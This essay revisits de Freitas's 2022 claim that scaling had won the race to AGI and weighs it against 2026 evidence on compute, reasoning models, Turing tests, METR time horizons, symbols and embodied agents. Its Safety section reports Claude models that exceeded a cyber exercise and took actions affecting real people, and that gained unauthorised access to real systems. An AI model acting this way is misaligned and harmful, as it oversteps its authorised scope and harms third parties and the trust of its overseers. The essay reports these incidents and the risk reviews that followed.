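Across Ho's interval, compute's share ranges from 29 to 70 percent. Compute clearly mattered a great deal, but these figures do not show that it mattered more than everything else.

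The division also assumes that an improvement in method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most of the later refinements they tested gave the same modest gain at every scale.

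Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data contributed another 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a log scale, and everything else comes to a factor of about 2.6. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, anyone who measures progress against the LSTM while compute keeps growing can mistake the growing advantage of a single older invention for a steady stream of new inventions.

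This helps de Freitas's case more than the growth rates do. The transformer and the Chinchilla result both predate his thread. If most of the later gains in efficiency came from applying those two ideas at larger scale, much of what people call algorithmic progress was scaling.

But Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had about 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that they extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Their reconstruction ends in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another possible explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. With less compute, they might have found other methods.

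Ho suspects that better data also accounts for much of the gain. Developers now filter web text heavily and train on text written by other models. He notes that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which data explains better than scale does. This could also count partly in de Freitas's favor, since his list included "INNOVATIVE DATA".

### The two people the thread called right

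Sutskever, who had helped start the era of scaling, was among the first of its leaders to announce its end. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to learn from. In the November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

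Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since human ancestors needed to see and move well for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Sutskever inferred that people have a better general way of learning, which researchers could in principle discover.

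One part of it may be what RL researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thought that a value function would make RL more efficient but would not by itself fix poor generalisation. He declined to describe his own ideas about that, so nobody outside his company can judge them. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

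Sutton is further from de Freitas's position. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. He reasons that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent learns is an approximation that it must keep correcting. He considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because "all learning is continual". A standard language model, by contrast, stops changing its parameters when training ends.

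A network that keeps training on new material tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with methods he and Javed have worked on. His position is consistent with "The Bitter Lesson", since an agent that learns throughout its life is still a general method that can use more computation, but it contradicts the idea that the game was over in 2022. Sutton also does not support Marcus's hopes for symbols, because he wants less human knowledge in AI. He calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

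### Marcus and the defenders of scaling

In his February 2025 article, Marcus wrote that "pure scaling has not worked". His best example was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still invented an earthquake and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He accepted that inference-time compute would help for a while. But he noticed that everyone demonstrated it on mathematics and code, where developers can generate endless verified examples, and he doubted it would work as well in the open-ended real world.

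Marcus named de Freitas as someone who believed AGI could be reached "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs". He quoted de Freitas's thread as far as "compute efficient" and replaced the rest of the list with "[etc]", which removed memory, modalities and new kinds of data. In 2022 he had been fairer and admitted that de Freitas wanted more than size. The 2025 verdict is well supported against the slogan "scale is all you need", but much weaker against the thread itself.

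By December 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus felt that the field was coming round to his view, citing doubts from Sutton and others. He renewed his call for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Sutskever and Sutton share his dissatisfaction with scaling, but they are looking for better learning methods rather than a neurosymbolic approach.

Amodei said in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 hypothesis and had seen little that did not fit it. Demis Hassabis took a position in between. In December 2025 he said that laboratories must push scaling "to the maximum" because it would be at least a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety" of it (The Hans India, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*). But he told Big Technology that, if pressed, he would guess that AGI needs one or two more big innovations.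 He added that "scaling up" itself involves innovation. De Freitas's thread uses the word in the same broad sense, which makes its claim hard to test.

Hassabis has since grown more confident. In May 2026 he thought AGI could arrive within four years, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that this reflected a growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that later in the year he expected it within two to three years.

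### Where the gains of 2026 came from

Laboratories attributed gains to both old and new forms of scaling. Amodei said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that RL was now showing the same pattern. His account is compatible with the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found, because progress along an S-shaped curve looks steady in the middle, before it levels off.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. By November, Epoch AI put the rise in its own index at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for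 models without reasoning.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models appeared. Marcus had predicted roughly this pattern. Epoch AI also could not separate the effects of RL, longer reasoning and greater inference-time compute, because all three arrived within a few months.

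Epoch AI's November summary nevertheless describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". That fits the period since 2020 better than the year Ho described, when models' abilities rose without much more training compute.

The new forms of scaling may also have needed unusually little compute at first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A developer starting from there could increase RL about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, each doubling of RL would increase total compute by at least half. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if RL was behind the recent acceleration, that pace could probably continue for little more than another year.

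AI laboratories have kept buying compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

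## The claim checked against the models of 2026

### What became of the list

By late 2026 researchers had made progress on everything de Freitas listed, though much less on safety than on the rest. Scaling's share of that progress is harder to judge, because most items needed a change of method as well as more compute.

| Item | Position by late 2026 | Scaling or new method |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger | Training compute for the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year | Scaling |
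| Safer | Models still took harmful actions that nobody had authorised | Unsolved |
| Compute efficient | Each year developers needed between a half and a sixth of the compute for the same ability | Disputed |
| Faster at sampling | Anthropic sold a mode up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the price | Mostly engineering |
| Smarter memory | Some models could take in a million tokens, compared with Gato's 1,024 | Both |
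| More modalities | Single models could read text and images and also draw | Both |
| Innovative data | Developers used text written by other models and simulated tasks with automatic scoring | New methods, then scaled |
| On/offline | RL had become a standard stage of training, but standard models stopped learning after it | An old method, newly applied to language models and then scaled |

OpenAI recently gave the first item some support. It published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code, measured before any RL. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the fear in 2024 that pretraining had stopped producing gains. But the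 faster trend covers less than a year, and the figures do not show whether it came from larger models, better data or new methods.

S4, de Freitas's example of research on memory, has descendants in current models. In 2023 Albert Gu, who led the work on S4, and Tri Dao published Mamba, in which the update to the running summary depends on the incoming token. The network can therefore store a name and discard a filler word. A fixed-length summary still cannot hold everything, so developers usually combine such layers with ordinary attention, which keeps every earlier token available. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of 2025 have nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their designs, so it is unclear how far S4's approach has spread.

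The simulated tasks in the table are called RL environments. A typical one gives the model a broken program to repair and runs tests on the result. An environment can supply almost unlimited practice, but someone has to build it and find a score worth maximising. De Freitas could fairly claim such environments as "INNOVATIVE DATA", but they differ from a larger set of the kind of recordings Gato learned from.

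### Safety

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise where it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

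Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three other incidents, after a misconfiguration put the models online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures in the company's operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. More capability does not obviously cure either fault, and it gives a model more ways to do damage.

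In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the reasoning for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

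If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, scaling will weaken that reason, and may have already started to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. De Freitas was right to call safety a great challenge, but listing it among the "scaling challenges" looks less justified now than it did in 2022.

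### The Turing test

De Freitas said in 2022 that Gato was "far still" from passing a real Turing test. Less than three years later, other models passed one version of the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human. They ran the test with 126 students and then with 158 people recruited online.

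If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick it as the human half the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent. In a later round with 205 new participants and 15 minutes of conversation, they picked GPT-5 59 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 again 56 percent, and ELIZA 17 percent. The extra time did not help judges identify the newer programs.

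These scores depended on the researchers' instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36 percent and Llama 3.1 to 38. Judges took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The judges were not AI experts, who might have asked better questions.

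De Freitas did not say how far he meant by "far still," so the result cannot refute him. If he meant decades, he was too cautious. The test is little help in deciding whether AGI has arrived, because a model can pass by appearing less knowledgeable than it is.

### Marcus's tests for AGI

About two weeks after the thread, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus responded with an open letter and offered to bet $100,000, a stake that other people soon raised to $500,000. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with the definition. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus set five tests and agreed to lose if AI passed at least three of them in 2029. He later specified that a single system had to do it. Musk had not replied a week later.

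| Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on | Untested on Marcus's terms |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives | Untested on Marcus's terms |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Unmet |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unmet; models write programs of this length, but not reliably without bugs |
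| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a symbolic form that software can verify | Met for some very hard proofs |

The best evidence on the last test is from October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was also in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI published both versions that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One proof doesn't show that the models can handle "arbitrary proofs", but most proofs in the literature are easier than this one.

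Marcus ordered his tests from those easiest for most people to those that need great expertise. AI has so far succeeded most clearly on the last test and failed most clearly on the cooking test. Whole novels now fit into a model's context, so a fair trial might well find that one system already passes the first two tests in addition to the last, for a total of three. The outcome could then depend on how strictly the judges read "accurately" and "reliably".

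As with Alexander's bet on image models, any design may win, so a defeat for Marcus would not show that only scale was missing.

### Task length and the remaining failures

To measure a model's ability, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months.

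Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the early part of the trend more than on the recent part, since the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular above half an hour.

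A bigger problem is that such tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. For an 80 percent chance of success, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Naam is criticizing extrapolation from benchmark scores, so METR's measurements could be sound and still mislead people about what AI can do in an office.

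The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so more than half of its work still fell short of that standard. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent.

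Many of the remaining failures involve judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can write a program that recognises a good research direction, and it may take years to find out whether a direction was good.

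This suggests that models lack feedback more than size. A larger model would not obviously do better without reliable feedback. De Freitas could reply that this is a data problem, and data was on his list. Marcus could reply that people acquire judgement without a million scored attempts, so the models are missing something about how people learn. We can't tell from today's failures which of them is right, and the rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that any of those failures may not be permanent.

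### Symbols

De Freitas had written that large networks can easily make and use symbols. Language models now write most kinds of program and can produce proofs that pass a formal checker. On his reading, this settles whether networks can handle symbols, because nobody built a logic module into them. They learned to write Python and Lean as they learned to write English, by predicting tokens and then practising, and they use an interpreter much as a person uses a calculator.

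Marcus sees the same systems as the hybrid he had asked for. Code interpreters and proof checkers are classical symbolic software, which follows hand-written rules exactly, while networks do not. If a network becomes reliable only when such software runs its programs and rejects its bad proofs, then the network alone was not enough. Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he advised treating deep learning "simply as one tool among many", and he quoted that advice in his letter to Musk.

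The local smoothing proof fits de Freitas's reading slightly better, because the models had the argument a day before the Lean version, which only confirmed it. But the models could have run code during the search, and they could have learned much of their skill from training against automatic checkers.

Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same hard problems with and without its interpreter and checker, using the same amount of compute each time. If the model did far worse without these tools, Marcus would have a strong case that they supply part of the reasoning, but if it did almost as well, they would be conveniences. Epoch AI found that progress had not accelerated on its only measure that excluded outside tools, which slightly supports his case, though that measure had little early data.

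To test the role of checkers in training, researchers could train two copies of a model by RL, one with scores from a proof checker and the other with scores from a second neural network, and then test both without tools. They could also measure how errors grow with length. A system that has learned a rule, such as how to carry digits in addition, should be able to apply it to numbers much longer than any in its training data. A sudden collapse in accuracy on longer numbers would suggest that the system hasn't learned the rule, but a gradual decline would prove little, because people also make more mistakes on long sums.

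Even perfect results might not end the argument, because part of it is about where symbols belong. De Freitas never said that networks should work without symbolic tools. The models of 2026 support his view that, in practice, researchers did not have to build symbols into the network itself. They do not show that a network can do without symbolic software altogether, and Marcus can fairly claim that he expected combining the two to work.

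### Gato's successors

Gato was meant to be a single network for many bodies and tasks. Researchers at Apple and Georgia Tech pursued the same goal in 2024 with the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), which controls simulated robots, plays video games and operates phone apps. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure et al., 2024) describes three changes to Gato's method.

GEA's developers started from a model of about 7 billion parameters that had already learned from text and images on the web, whereas Gato was trained from scratch. They also replaced Gato's 1,024 equal bins for movements with a learned code. The first token of the code identifies the closest of 512 stored movements, and the second, from another set of 512, corrects the remaining error. Two tokens can therefore describe a whole movement precisely, where Gato needed one for each joint. After training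 GEA on 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts, the developers had it practise in simulators using RL.

Practice raised GEA's success rate at picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses from 60.5 to 82.5 percent, and on a household planning task from 15.5 to 50 percent. An agent that practises has to learn how to recover from mistakes, which recordings of experts rarely show.

To measure transfer, Szot and colleagues trained a smaller version, with about 500 million parameters, on each domain separately and then on all of them together. They also trained one without pretraining on web data.

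| Test (scores in percent) | One domain | All domains | Without web pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in a simulated house | 54.5 | 57.0 | 9.0 |
| Following instructions with a simulated robot arm | 35.5 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| Procgen video games | 23.7 | 24.5 | 7.4 |
| Android apps | 48.9 | 50.5 | 14.1 |
| Navigating a grid world | 82.1 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Training on everything helped in all five cases, whereas Gato had played Atari worse than a specialist of the same size. But four of the gains were under three points, and with around 200 trials per test, any one of them could be due to chance. Only the robot arm improved clearly, and much of the other data also came from robot arms. As with Gato, transfer was strongest between similar tasks.

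Web pretraining clearly helps. Text and images had helped Gato with only one of its four withheld tasks, but GEA was nearly useless without them. Most of the benefit came from the part of the network that processes images. Larger base models also did better, as de Freitas would have expected. GEA still could not control a new kind of body without further training, and it reached only 32.7 percent of expert level on Atari, barely above Gato's 31.

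Robot developers have since reported that skills can transfer between robot bodies. Google DeepMind said that Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, could perform tasks on a humanoid that it had learned only on a two-armed tabletop robot. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that year that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens in homes absent from its training data, though tidying a kitchen is much easier than cooking in one. Both companies were describing their own systems.

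General models are also getting better at robotics. Claude Fable 5.2, which people mostly use for coding and office work, scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the test itself, and success in simulation often doesn't carry over to real machines. Still, this is the sort of breadth Gato's developers were hoping for, in a model that started from language.

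### De Freitas's later view

De Freitas left DeepMind and became a vice-president at Microsoft AI, where he joined a team working on images, video and interactive games, according to Microsoft AI's *Nando de Freitas* (2025). In a June 2026 post, he called multi-stage training a "local minimum" and proposed replacing it with continual interaction and causal learning.

Multi-stage training is the standard recipe of pretraining followed by further stages such as RL, and GEA's developers used a version of it. In training, a local minimum is a point where any small change makes the result worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. De Freitas was therefore saying that laboratories could keep refining the recipe and never reach a better one.

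He proposes instead that an agent learn continually from the results of its own actions. Recordings can mislead a learner about cause and effect. In hospital records, for example, the patients who receive the strongest drugs are often the ones who die, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. A system that only observes might conclude that the drugs kill, whereas one that can vary the treatment can find out what they do. This criticism also applies to his own earlier system, Gato, which learned entirely by observation.

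Some of this was already in the thread. "On/offline" covers learning from interaction, and de Freitas had said that research was still needed. He also still wants a general learning method without hand-built rules, which keeps him close to Sutton, who likewise wants agents to learn throughout their lives. But if the main recipe is a local minimum, making it bigger and faster will not be enough, and de Freitas was wrong to say in 2022 that the game was over.
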